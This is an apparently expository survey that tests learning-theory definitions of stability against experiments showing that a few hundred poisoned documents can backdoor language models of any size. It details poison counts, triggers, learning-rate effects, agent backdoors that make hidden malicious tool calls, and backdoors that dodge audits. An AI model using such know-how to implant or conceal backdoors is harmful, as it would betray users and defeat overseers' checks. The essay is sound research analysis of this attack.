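# Can stability theory explain how few poisoned examples implant backdoors in large models?

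## Backdoors, and what stability of a learning algorithm means

A learning algorithm takes examples and returns a model, a rule for predicting new cases. Theorists call the algorithm stable if changing one example barely changes the model it returns. For many standard algorithms, they have proved that the effect of a single example shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

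Backdoor attacks are hard to reconcile with this account. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a few poisoned examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a chosen word or pattern appears in its input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could backdoor language models of every size they trained, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. If the effect of each example shrinks as 1/n, a fixed number of poisoned examples should have almost no effect once the training data is large enough. Explaining the discrepancy first requires settling what "stable" means, because the literature offers several definitions that have different implications for backdoors.

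### Training, loss and risk

An example can be a photograph with a label or, for a language model, a document. The training set S is the list of examples z₁, …, zₙ from which the algorithm learns. Classical theory assumes that all n examples, and the test cases, are drawn independently from one unknown distribution D. A loss function ℓ(f, z) measures how badly a model f does on an example z. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that followed.

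*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) compares two averages of the loss. The population risk is the average loss on a fresh draw from D, which we cannot compute because D is unknown. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n training examples. It is easy to compute but tends to be lower than the population risk, because the model was trained on those examples. The generalisation error is the gap between the two risks.

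Large models learn by stochastic gradient descent or a close relative of it. The algorithm starts from some setting w of the model's parameters, picks a training example z (in practice a small batch), and works out which small change to w would lower the loss on z fastest. Then it takes a short step that way:

w ← w − α ∇ℓ(w; z)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and α is the size of the step. The algorithm then repeats this with another example. In a single pass over a million examples, taken one at a time, each example sets the direction of only one of the million steps. This is an informal reason to expect that no single example has much effect on the trained model.

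### Poisoned examples, triggers and backdoors

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A poisoned example is one that the attacker has inserted or altered to change the model. A backdoor is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a word, string or pattern that the attacker chooses. A triggered input is a test input with the trigger added.

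Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, made what NIST counts as the first attack of this kind. They put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class. The resulting network matched the state of the art on ordinary images but misclassified images with the patch. In the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add examples. One of their triggers was a pair of reading glasses. After they added around 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, the system identified faces with the trigger as the target person more than 90% of the time.

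That percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. A text generator has no target label, so experimenters choose a behaviour they can check. In one series of runs, Souly and colleagues counted how often the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The attacker also wants the model's other behaviour to stay the same, because a model that does badly on ordinary inputs gives people a reason to inspect it.

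If 50 of 600,000 training images are poisoned, the poison count k is 50 and the poison fraction k/n is about 0.008%. If the dataset grows to 60 million images with the same 50 poisoned, the count is still 50 but the fraction is a hundred times smaller. Anthropic notes in its account of the 250-document study, which it helped run, that earlier work on poisoning during pretraining typically assumed an attacker who controls a percentage of the data.

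If each of k poisoned examples has an effect of at most 1/n, together they have an effect of at most k/n, which is the poison fraction. This suggests that a backdoor's success should depend on the fraction of poisoned examples, but the experiments suggest that it depends on their number. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents that call software tools, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, and sorting the same training runs by poison fraction showed no steady trend.

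Theorists still often state their results in fractions, so a fixed number of poisoned examples appears as a fraction that shrinks towards zero as the clean data grows. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) does this. It gives the poison as a fraction of one of two equally large classes, which is twice the fraction of the whole training set.

### The mean as a learning algorithm

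Perhaps the simplest algorithm with provable stability is one that computes a mean. Its training set consists of n values between 0 and 1, and its model is a single number, the mean, which serves as the prediction for any new value. Replace one value, and the sum changes by at most 1, so the mean changes by at most 1/n. Replace k values, and it changes by at most k/n. (Removing a value, instead of replacing it, also moves the mean by at most 1/n.)

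If 1,000 values have a mean of 0.4, changing one of them from 0 to 1 raises the mean to 0.401. An attacker who changes 250 zeros to ones raises it to 0.65, which is a serious distortion. With a million values and the same starting mean, 250 such changes raise it only to 0.40025, and with a billion values, to 0.40000025. Choosing the values carefully does not help the attacker, because the bound holds for any choice.

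The mean, however, gives the same prediction for every input, so it cannot contain a backdoor. When a model's predictions depend on the input, they can change a great deal on a few inputs and hardly at all on the rest. Whether such a change counts as instability depends on the definition of stability.

### Five definitions

The standard definitions of stability come from *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002). A(S) is the model that algorithm A returns from training set S, and S∖i is S without its i-th example. The key quantity is the influence of a training example, which is the change in the model's output or loss on a given input when that example is added, removed or replaced. Bousquet and Elisseeff remove one example and require the change in loss to stay below some number β. Their four notions of stability differ in what they average before comparing the result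 with β.

Hypothesis stability averages over both the training set and the test input. For every position i,

E over S and z of |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

where E stands for the average over random draws from D. An algorithm can satisfy this and still react violently to some examples on some inputs, provided that those cases are rare.

Pointwise hypothesis stability also averages over training sets, but it measures the loss at the very example that was there and then is gone:

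E over S of |ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ)| ≤ β

Roughly, it bounds how much an algorithm relies on having seen an example in order to do well on it.

Error stability takes the training set at its worst and averages over test inputs only. For every S and every i,

|E over z of ℓ(A(S), z) − E over z of ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

This measure averages over inputs before subtracting, so a model that improves on half of its inputs and gets equally worse on the other half shows no change.

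Uniform stability averages over nothing. For every S, every i and every z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

This is the strongest of the four notions. If the loss only measures whether a prediction is right or wrong, β is 0 when removing an example never changes whether any prediction is right, and 1 otherwise. For classifiers, Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore apply the notion to the real-valued score that determines the label.

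A fifth notion comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. On-average-replace-one stability swaps an example for a fresh one instead of removing it. Let Sⁱ be the training set in which a new draw z′ᵢ has taken the place of zᵢ. The requirement is

|(1/n) Σᵢ E of [ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′ᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ)]| ≤ β

with the average running over the training set, the replacements and all n positions. Each term compares the loss on z′ᵢ of a model that trained on it with the loss of one that did not. Nothing here is at its worst, and since the differences keep their signs they can cancel.

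An invented algorithm shows how far apart the five can be. Each example consists of a sentence and a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance between the predicted and true numbers. For ordinary sentences, the algorithm predicts the mean of all n training numbers. For sentences that contain a particular nonsense word, it predicts the mean over only the training sentences that contain it, or 0 if there are none. Let p be the share of sentences in D that contain the word.

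Uniform stability fails however large n is, because the word may occur only once in the training set, with the number 1. Removing that sentence drops the prediction for every sentence with the word from 1 to 0. Hypothesis stability holds with β = 1/n. A removal can affect the prediction for a test sentence with the word only if the removed sentence also has the word, and the chance that both do is p². The prediction then moves by at most 1/N, where N is the number of training sentences with the word, and 1/N is on average at most 1/(np). Test sentences with the word therefore contribute at most p² · 1/(np) = p/n. Ordinary test sentences add at most (1 − p)/n, which brings the total to 1/n, the same as for the plain mean. The rest of the table follows from similar arithmetic.

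| Notion | Training set | Loss measured at | β for the plain mean | β for the nonsense-word algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | average | a random test input | 1/n | at most 1/n |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | average | the removed example | 1/n | at most 2/n |
| Error stability | worst | all test inputs, averaged first | 1/n | can be about p, at any n |
| Uniform stability | worst | the worst test input | 1/n | 1, at any n |
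| On-average-replace-one stability | average | the newly inserted example | 1/n | at most 2/n |

Now suppose the word is absent from the clean data, and an attacker adds 250 sentences that contain it, each paired with the number 1. The prediction for any sentence with the word is then 1, whether n is a thousand or a billion. The attack shifts the prediction for ordinary sentences by at most 250/n. A fixed number of poisoned examples therefore implants a backdoor in an algorithm that is stable under three of the five definitions.

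The error-stability row also corrects Bousquet and Elisseeff's remark that hypothesis stability implies error stability. Under their printed definitions it does not, because error stability must hold for every training set, while hypothesis stability need only hold on average over training sets. With p at 1%, the nonsense-word algorithm satisfies hypothesis stability with β = 1/n but can miss error stability by a wide margin. The implication does hold if error stability is also averaged over training sets. Uniform stability implies all the others under either definition of error stability.

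Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a real case of the same split, which they credit to Kutin and Niyogi. The data are zeros and ones, and the algorithm guesses whichever is more common in the training set. Removing one example can change the guess only when the two are tied or nearly tied, and with n random examples the chance of that is at most of order 1/√n. (For a million fair coin flips, the probability of an exact tie is about 0.0008.) But the possible training sets always include tied ones. For large n, an algorithm can pass a worst-case version of the test only if it gives the same answer whatever the data.

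Worst-case definitions also let us bound the effect of an attacker who changes many examples at once. If removing one example changes the loss on any input by at most β, then replacing one changes it by at most 2β, since a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. Replacing k examples one at a time turns a clean training set into a poisoned one. Uniform stability applies to every training set along the way, including the partly poisoned ones, so the total change in loss is at most 2kβ. The same argument does not work for hypothesis stability, because its bound concerns typical draws from D, and a training set with 250 doctored documents is not one.

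### Why theorists wanted stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm "stable" only if its β falls as 1/n. They set that threshold because the theory was meant to bound the gap between training error and test error. Devroye, Rogers and Wagner had begun this work in the 1970s with nearest-neighbour rules, which label a new case according to the most similar training examples. The usual method bounded the gap by the size of the set of models an algorithm could choose from, but for nearest neighbours that set has no useful limit. They instead bounded the gap using the rule's sensitivity to single training examples.

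Hardt and colleagues give a version of the argument for randomised algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent. It starts with a training set S and a fresh example z′ᵢ drawn from the same distribution. A(S) has not seen z′ᵢ, so its loss on z′ᵢ equals the population risk on average. A(Sⁱ) has trained on z′ᵢ, which plays the same role in Sⁱ as zᵢ does in S, so its loss on z′ᵢ, averaged over all positions, equals the average empirical risk. The expected generalisation error is therefore the average difference between the two losses. If swapping one example never changes the expected loss on any input by more than ε, the expected generalisation error cannot exceed ε.

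On-average-replace-one stability is defined by exactly this average difference, so it is equivalent to a small expected gap, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove. They also prove that, in a very general setting, a problem is learnable if and only if some algorithm comes close to minimising the empirical risk and is stable in a somewhat stronger sense.

Bousquet and Elisseeff want more than an average. They prove that under uniform stability, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

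population risk ≤ empirical risk + 2β + (4nβ + L) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where L is the largest possible loss. The product nβ explains the threshold. For the mean of a million values, with β = 1/n, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap comes to about 0.006. If β fell only as 1/√n, the same formula would give about 4.9, which is worthless for a loss that never exceeds 1.

This analysis does not include an attacker. Bousquet and Elisseeff say that they mainly study the randomness of sampling, and in their set-up a replacement example is also drawn from D. The proof relies on this symmetry between old and new examples, and a poisoned example breaks it. The population risk is also an average over D, in which the trigger hardly ever occurs. Even a correct guarantee about the generalisation error may therefore imply very little about triggered inputs.

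Few authors have discussed backdoors in terms of stability, so possible answers have to be pieced together from theorems and experiments designed for other purposes. Uniform stability of order 1/n rules out a backdoor with a fixed poison count once the number of training examples, n, is large, so anyone who relies on it must conclude that the training of large language models lacks it. Average stability, the family of notions that average over training sets, test inputs or both, is compatible with a backdoor but does not predict one. Prediction stability applies directly to the attack, since it requires the prediction on a given input to stay the same whichever examples, up to a set number, an attacker replaces. Differential privacy limits how far any one example can shift the probability of any outcome of training, and NIST lists it as a defence against targeted poisoning, though one that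 may reduce accuracy. Feldman's work suggests that learning well requires some instability, because a learner has to memorise some of its training labels to come near the best possible accuracy. Seddik and Seddik look for the cause in feature learning, in which the model's internal representation changes during training to fit the data. They calculate that feature learning lets a much weaker trigger succeed when the poison fraction is small.

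## How many poisoned examples a backdoor takes

Earlier work measured poisoning as a percentage of the pretraining data, the bulk text from which a language model first learns. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, gave their attacker 0.1% of the data and succeeded with several kinds of backdoor. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a given share always meant the same number of poisoned documents. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share means more documents. A model with 13 billion parameters might be trained on 260 billion tokens, the words and word fragments into which text is split. At the average length of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents. If attackers needed a fixed share, the size of large models would help protect them.

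### The pretraining runs

To test this, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text. They trained each of the eight combinations of model size and text amount with every poison count and three random seeds, which gave 72 models.

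The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Experimenters can test for this crude behavior during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show only after further training. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 was enough to indicate noticeably degraded text.

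The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, which raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the fraction of poisoned tokens, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest.

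A weakness of this comparison is that model size and clean data grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, so their greater susceptibility might have made up for the greater dilution, a possibility Souly and colleagues also raise. The extra runs on the smaller models help address this because they vary the data while holding the model fixed. At 600 million parameters, an attack with 100 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens (about 0.0028% of the text) failed, but one with 250 documents in 24 billion tokens succeeded, even though the poisoned fraction was lower (about 0.0018%).

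In the charts that Anthropic published, the 600-million-parameter models began to respond to the trigger after reading between 150 and 250 poisoned documents, whether they trained on the usual amount of text, half of it or double it. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters needed slightly fewer, about 100 to 125, although they read far more clean text between one poisoned document and the next. The charts also suggest that the attacks with 100 documents only narrowly failed on the larger models.

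A second set of runs used the switch from English to German. The team took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it with poisoned text mixed in, at shares from 0.1% to 5%. At lower shares, the model trained on much more clean text before reaching a given number of poisoned examples, yet runs with equal numbers of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch did raise the number needed. The team also trained three versions of Pythia, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary pretraining, on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. All three had a strong backdoor after four such batches, so the fourfold difference in earlier clean text had no visible effect.

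### Fine-tuning, and how success scales with data

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It takes much less compute than pretraining, so experimenters can vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples into training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again almost entirely determined whether the attack succeeded.

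They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through the company's fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to teach it the switch into German with a success rate above 80%, at dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. This is the clearest test of dilution in their work, because the model stayed the same while the dataset grew a hundredfold.

The threshold also depends on how the model is trained. Raising the setting that controls the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 1 to 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 90 to 20. This effect was larger than any observed from adding clean data.

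In an appendix they searched for formulas that describe the success rate in terms of the poison count k and the dataset size n. For Llama they obtained

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

The exponent shrinks towards zero as k grows, so success climbs towards 86%. Solving for k shows how little n matters. To reach a success rate s, an attacker needs

k = [ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/s)] / 0.151

where ln is the natural logarithm. The dataset size enters only through the logarithm of its logarithm. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 20 when n is 100,000. Squaring the size of the dataset adds fewer than five poisoned examples, whatever the target.

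The paper's formula for pretraining does not contain n. It reaches 80% at a k of about 3, so k appears to count whole poisoned batches rather than single examples.

These formulas summarize the runs but aren't reliable enough to predict what happens at a billion examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions fit equally well over the range they studied, and that the result depends on which mathematical operations they allow. The printed constants are also rough. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/n)^(0.9^k), implies that 32 to 37 poisoned examples are enough for 80% success, but the runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding could explain the gap, because changing 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the predicted number.

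### Other behaviours need other numbers

The best-known figure from this research, 250 poisoned examples, comes from one behaviour in one setting. *SilentCall* studies a backdoored agent that makes an extra, malicious tool call once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year. The paper fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. It counted a backdoor as installed if the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered inputs.

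No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when almost half the training set was poisoned. Success was common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the boundary, it depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. *SilentCall* varies the two numbers separately, so its results can distinguish the effect of the poison count from that of the poison fraction. But the amount of clean data varies only fourfold, so the results provide little evidence about very large clean datasets.

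Lelle (2026) needed far fewer poisoned examples in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Lelle trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model, and poisoned them so that they classified any prompt containing the trigger as harmless. The base model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the training data included 546 clean examples.

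The attack success rate was under 2% with 10 poisoned examples, averaged 31% with 15 and 92% with 23, and reached 100% with 25. A model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer examples. The attack succeeded 58% of the time with 5, and the rate leveled off by 15. With 25 poisoned examples, halving the adapter's rank (a measure of its capacity) cut the average success rate on the smaller model from 100% to 53%.

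Lelle used the same clean examples throughout, so the number and fraction of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Lelle also fixed training at 200 steps, in which the model trained on each example five or six times. With the number of steps fixed, adding clean data would have reduced how often the model trained on each poisoned example, which could by itself make the fraction appear to matter.

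The models, training settings and behaviours all differ between *SilentCall* and Lelle's work, so comparing them does not show why one backdoor takes 40 times as many examples as the other. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. With the same base model and LoRA set-up, a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence took hold between 640 and 896 training samples, while a more complex behaviour needed a training file of about 60,000 samples to work 70 to 77% of the time.

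Implanting a backdoor in an agent through pretraining seems harder still. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a malicious command even after several further stages of training on clean data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it ran the command at least once, a more generous measure than the usual attack success rate.

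When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in ordinary requests, the backdoor worked on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string, it worked on only 10.5% for the largest model. In tests of this weaker trigger at lower doses of poison, with one run per dose, success fell from 20% at the full dose to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish.

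All of these models were trained on the same amount of text, so lowering the dose reduced both the number of poisoned examples and their fraction of the data. Hu and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor contradict the claim that only the number matters. Like Lelle, they show that larger models can be more susceptible to the same dose. This makes the weakness in the main pretraining comparison more serious, and the runs that added clean data to a single model more important.

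### A trigger that never worked

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, attacked models that learn from DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. They used three triggers on each of two models, with 100 million and 800 million parameters. They aimed to make the model always continue with a fixed, biologically implausible sequence after the trigger.

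They report the amount of poison as a fraction. Below about 0.35%, no trigger worked. By about 1%, five of the six combinations of model and trigger worked on more than 90% of prompts. They raised the dose during training and tested the model at intervals to get the whole curve from one run. The count, the fraction and the total training therefore all changed together, and the result at 1% could equally well be the effect of a fixed number of poisoned sequences. Their fine-tuning experiment has a similar limitation. The attack worked 12% of the time with 860 poisoned sequences and 76% with 1,720, but the training set always contained 50,000 sequences, so the count and the fraction rose together.

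The sixth combination failed at every dose up to 2%, or about 27,000 poisoned sequences. The larger model processes DNA in blocks of six letters, and the last block of this trigger was the third most common in the clean data, occurring about 31 million times. When the researchers replaced parts of the trigger one at a time, they found that the model's next prediction depended mainly on that last block. The poisoned examples of the block conflicted with millions of ordinary ones. There were 0.9 poisoned occurrences of it for every thousand natural ones, compared with 4.5 and 3.9 for the two triggers that worked. A nearly identical trigger worked on the smaller model, which processes DNA one letter at a time.

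One failure is thin evidence for a general rule, but it suggests a limit on the claim that the amount of clean data does not matter. If a trigger resembles something common, its natural occurrences will grow in proportion to the clean data, and a fixed number of poisoned examples should eventually stop working. Koilakos and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset, so this is an inference from their explanation. It agrees with the nonsense-word algorithm described earlier, where 250 poisoned sentences controlled the prediction only because no clean sentence contained the word. If the word had been common, the clean sentences containing it would have outnumbered the poisoned ones and determined the prediction.

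The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Poison needed | Clean data | Separates count from fraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, pretraining | more than 100 documents, at most 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Yes, over a fourfold range at fixed model size |
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 examples | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total | Yes |
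| *SilentCall*, hidden tool call | 750 to about 1,000 examples | 795 to 3,181 examples | Yes |
| Lelle, prompt classifier, 1.5 billion parameters | about 23 examples | 546 examples | No |
| Koilakos and colleagues, DNA, pretraining | up to about 1% of sequences | grows during each run | No |
| Hu and colleagues, malicious command | about 500,000 documents for 93% success | 100 billion tokens | No |

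### What a theory has to explain

Let k* be the smallest number of poisoned examples at which an attack works on most triggered inputs. A theory of backdoors has to explain why k* exists and why it varies so much between tasks. In fine-tuning alone, it ranges from about 20 to about 1,000 and shifts with the learning rate, model size, adapter capacity and choice of trigger. Success also rises steeply around k*, whereas each additional altered value shifts a mean by the same amount. In Lelle's first runs, 10 poisoned examples had no measurable effect and 25 had a complete effect.

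The theory must then explain why k* hardly depends on n. In the runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, k* stayed between 50 and 90 as n grew a hundredfold, so it rose by a factor of at most 1.8. If k* grows as a power of the dataset size, n^a, then a is at most about 0.13. This rules out growth in proportion to n for that task, and also growth as √n, which would have multiplied k* by ten. The result does not rule out a very small power of n or the double logarithm in the fitted formula, and no existing experiment can distinguish these from a true constant.

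The pretraining evidence is less precise, because the three poison counts show only that k* lies between 100 and 250 at each size, over a roughly 20-fold range of clean data. Those bounds alone would allow k* to grow as fast as n^0.3, although the training charts show the threshold falling slightly as models and datasets grow. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters, and no one appears to have published pretraining runs that test it there. Some fine-tuning experiments even show the opposite dependence on n. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones made the backdoor stronger. A theory should therefore predict a weak dependence on n over the ranges tested, but it need not predict that 250 documents will always be enough.

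Finally, the theory has to allow the model to change completely on triggered inputs but barely change on others. After Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, its scores on eight standard benchmarks were within one percentage point of the clean model's. Lelle's adapters classified ordinary prompts correctly about 95% of the time, with or without a working backdoor. The agents Hu and colleagues trained never ran the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the attack prompts with the trigger removed.

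This separation can fail when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones. In *SilentCall*, 31 of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples. Clean examples thus helped confine the behaviour to triggered inputs, although adding more of them did not stop the model from learning it.

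## Uniform stability: a bound on every input

Uniform stability is the only one of the five definitions that averages over neither the training set nor the test input. Its bound therefore holds even if an attacker builds a training set that would never arise by chance and tests the model on a string that no ordinary user would type. If large language models had uniform stability of order 1/n with a modest constant, their developers could be sure that 250 documents among a hundred million have almost no effect, without finding the documents, guessing the trigger or knowing what the attacker wanted.

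Hardt and colleagues give a version that suits modern training, in which the algorithm can make random choices, such as the order of the examples. They take two training sets of size n that differ in one example and compare the expected loss over those random choices. The largest possible difference, over all such pairs and all test inputs, is ε.

### One replacement at a time

The earlier argument for a total of 2kβ carries over to ε. If an attacker replaces k documents one at a time, each replacement changes the expected loss on a triggered input by at most ε, so together they change it by at most kε. (The factor of 2 disappears because ε already concerns replacements, whereas β concerns removals.)

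The argument also covers poisoned documents that work together. The 250th document might have no effect alone but a large one when the other 249 are present. The last step compares two sets that both contain those 249, so ε bounds that effect too.

### Running the argument backwards

The same argument gives a lower limit on influence when an attack works. A model scores 1 if it shows the attacker's behaviour on the triggered input and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is the probability of success over random seeds. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and attacks with 250 succeeded at every model size. If failure means a probability near 0 and success a probability near 1, then 150 replacements raised the probability by about 1, and at least one of them raised it by about 1/150 or more. This assumes the poisoned documents are interchangeable,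 which is reasonable because one recipe produced them all. Comparing the clean set with the 250-document set gives a limit of about 1/250 without that assumption.

A score of 0 or 1 is a crude measure, however, since it makes β as large as 1 even for an ordinary classifier. The perplexity measurements are more informative. The trigger raised perplexity by less than 50, the threshold for success, with 100 documents and by more than 200 with 250. At least one of the 150 additional documents must therefore have added at least one point of perplexity, in both the smallest and the largest models.

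If influence obeys a bound of the form C/n, where n is the number of training documents and C is a constant, C must be large enough for the bound to reach 1/150. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, the 600-million-parameter model trained on about 7.1 million documents (12 billion tokens) and the 13-billion-parameter model on about 155 million. C must therefore be at least 48,000 for the small model and at least 1.03 million for the large one, about a 20-fold increase. If C were 48,000 for both models, the 250 poisoned documents could have raised the backdoor's probability of success in the large model by at most 8 percentage points.

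Setting C at 1.03 million for both models would preserve the C/n form, but the bound would then allow seven documents to take the small model from no success to complete success, so it would offer that model hardly any protection. C may also depend on the model, since model size and dataset size grew together. The fine-tuning runs on GPT-3.5-turbo avoid this problem because they all used the same model. At most 90 poisoned examples took it to 80% success, so at least one example added about 0.9 percentage points or more. C must then be at least 9 for a training set of 1,000 and at least 890 for one of 100,000.

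A C/n bound with a fixed, useful constant therefore fails on triggered inputs. The bound may still hold for ordinary text, but uniform stability requires it to hold for every input, so the failure on triggered inputs is enough to rule out uniform stability with this bound. The next step is to find out which assumption behind the 1/n does not apply to these models.

### Where the 1/n comes from

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved 1/n stability for a family of methods that includes ridge regression and a version of the support vector machine. These methods choose the function f that minimises

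(1/n) Σ ℓ(f, zᵢ) + λ‖f‖²

The second term is a penalty on large, complicated functions, and λ sets its weight. The loss must be convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl and never downwards. Let σ be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the prediction, and let κ be the most that a prediction can change per unit of change in f. Their result is

β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λn)

The proof starts by removing one example, which deletes a term of weight 1/n from the objective. The gradient of that term has norm at most σκ/n. The penalty has curvature 2λ in every direction, so the solution moves by at most σκ/(2λn). The prediction on any input then changes by at most κ times that distance, and the loss by at most σ times the change in the prediction.

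So the 1/n rests on a λ that stays the same as the dataset grows. A toy backdoor makes the consequence visible. Take a model with a weight u that acts only when the trigger is present, so that only the k poisoned examples bear on it, and suppose that the attacker wants u = 1. With squared loss, the method minimises (k/n)(1 − u)² + λu², which gives

u = k / (k + λn)

With λ = 0.001 and 250 poisoned examples, u is 0.2 when n is a million and 0.00025 when n is a billion, so u depends on the poison fraction. But if λ shrinks as n grows so that λn stays at 100, u is 0.71 at every n and depends on the poison count instead. The general bound behaves the same way because it contains n only through λn. Keeping λn constant is a reasonable choice, since it amounts to adding a fixed penalty to the total loss instead of the average loss.

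Bousquet and Elisseeff stress that a method stable in their sense must tolerate a significant number of training errors. In the toy model with fixed λ, those errors are on the poisoned examples. There are so few of these examples that fitting them would lower the average loss by less than it would raise the penalty, so the method doesn't learn them.

### Gradient descent, step by step

Hardt and colleagues analysed stochastic gradient descent itself, which is closer to how language models are trained than solving for the exact minimum of a penalised loss. They compared two runs that start from the same parameters and make the same random choices, but use training sets that differ in one example, and they tracked the distance δ between the two sets of parameters.

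The analysis needs two constants. The first, L, is now the length of the longest possible gradient, rather than the largest possible loss as in the previous formula for the generalisation gap. One step can move the parameters by at most αL, and the loss can change by at most L per unit of distance. The second, the smoothness constant s, limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change.

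At each step there are two cases. With probability 1/n, the runs draw the example on which they differ. Each then moves by up to αL, possibly in opposite directions, which adds at most 2αL to δ. Otherwise both runs draw the same example, and the shape of the loss determines what happens to the distance between them. Hardt and colleagues call the resulting inequality the growth recursion. If a shared step multiplies the distance by at most η, and η is at least 1, then on average

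δ after the step ≤ η · δ before the step + 2αL/n

For a convex loss and steps no longer than 2/s, η is 1. Two balls rolling down the same bowl do not move apart, provided that neither overshoots too far. The distance after T steps is then at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes, and one more factor of L converts distance into loss:

ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

A strongly convex loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere. Each shared step with α no longer than 1/s then multiplies the distance by at most 1 − αγ, which is less than 1. (The recursion still holds for these losses, because the same contraction applies to the step with the differing example.) Contributions from early steps fade geometrically, and their sum cannot exceed 2L/(γn) however long training lasts. Hence

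ε ≤ 2L² / (γn)

This theorem also requires the parameters to stay within a bounded region, because the gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit as the parameters move away from the minimum.

### One pass over the data

In the convex bound, n appears in the denominator, but the sum of step sizes may grow with n as well. Suppose that training makes a single pass over the data with a fixed step size. Then T = n, the step sizes add up to αn, and the bound becomes

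ε ≤ (2L²/n) · αn = 2αL²

The bound does not depend on n, the size of the dataset. Each example sets the direction of exactly one step, which moves the parameters by at most αL, and later steps on a convex loss need not undo that movement, however many clean examples are added. With k poisoned examples, the loss can change by at most 2αL²k. An attack that needs to change the loss by m therefore requires at least m/(2αL²) poisoned examples, regardless of n.

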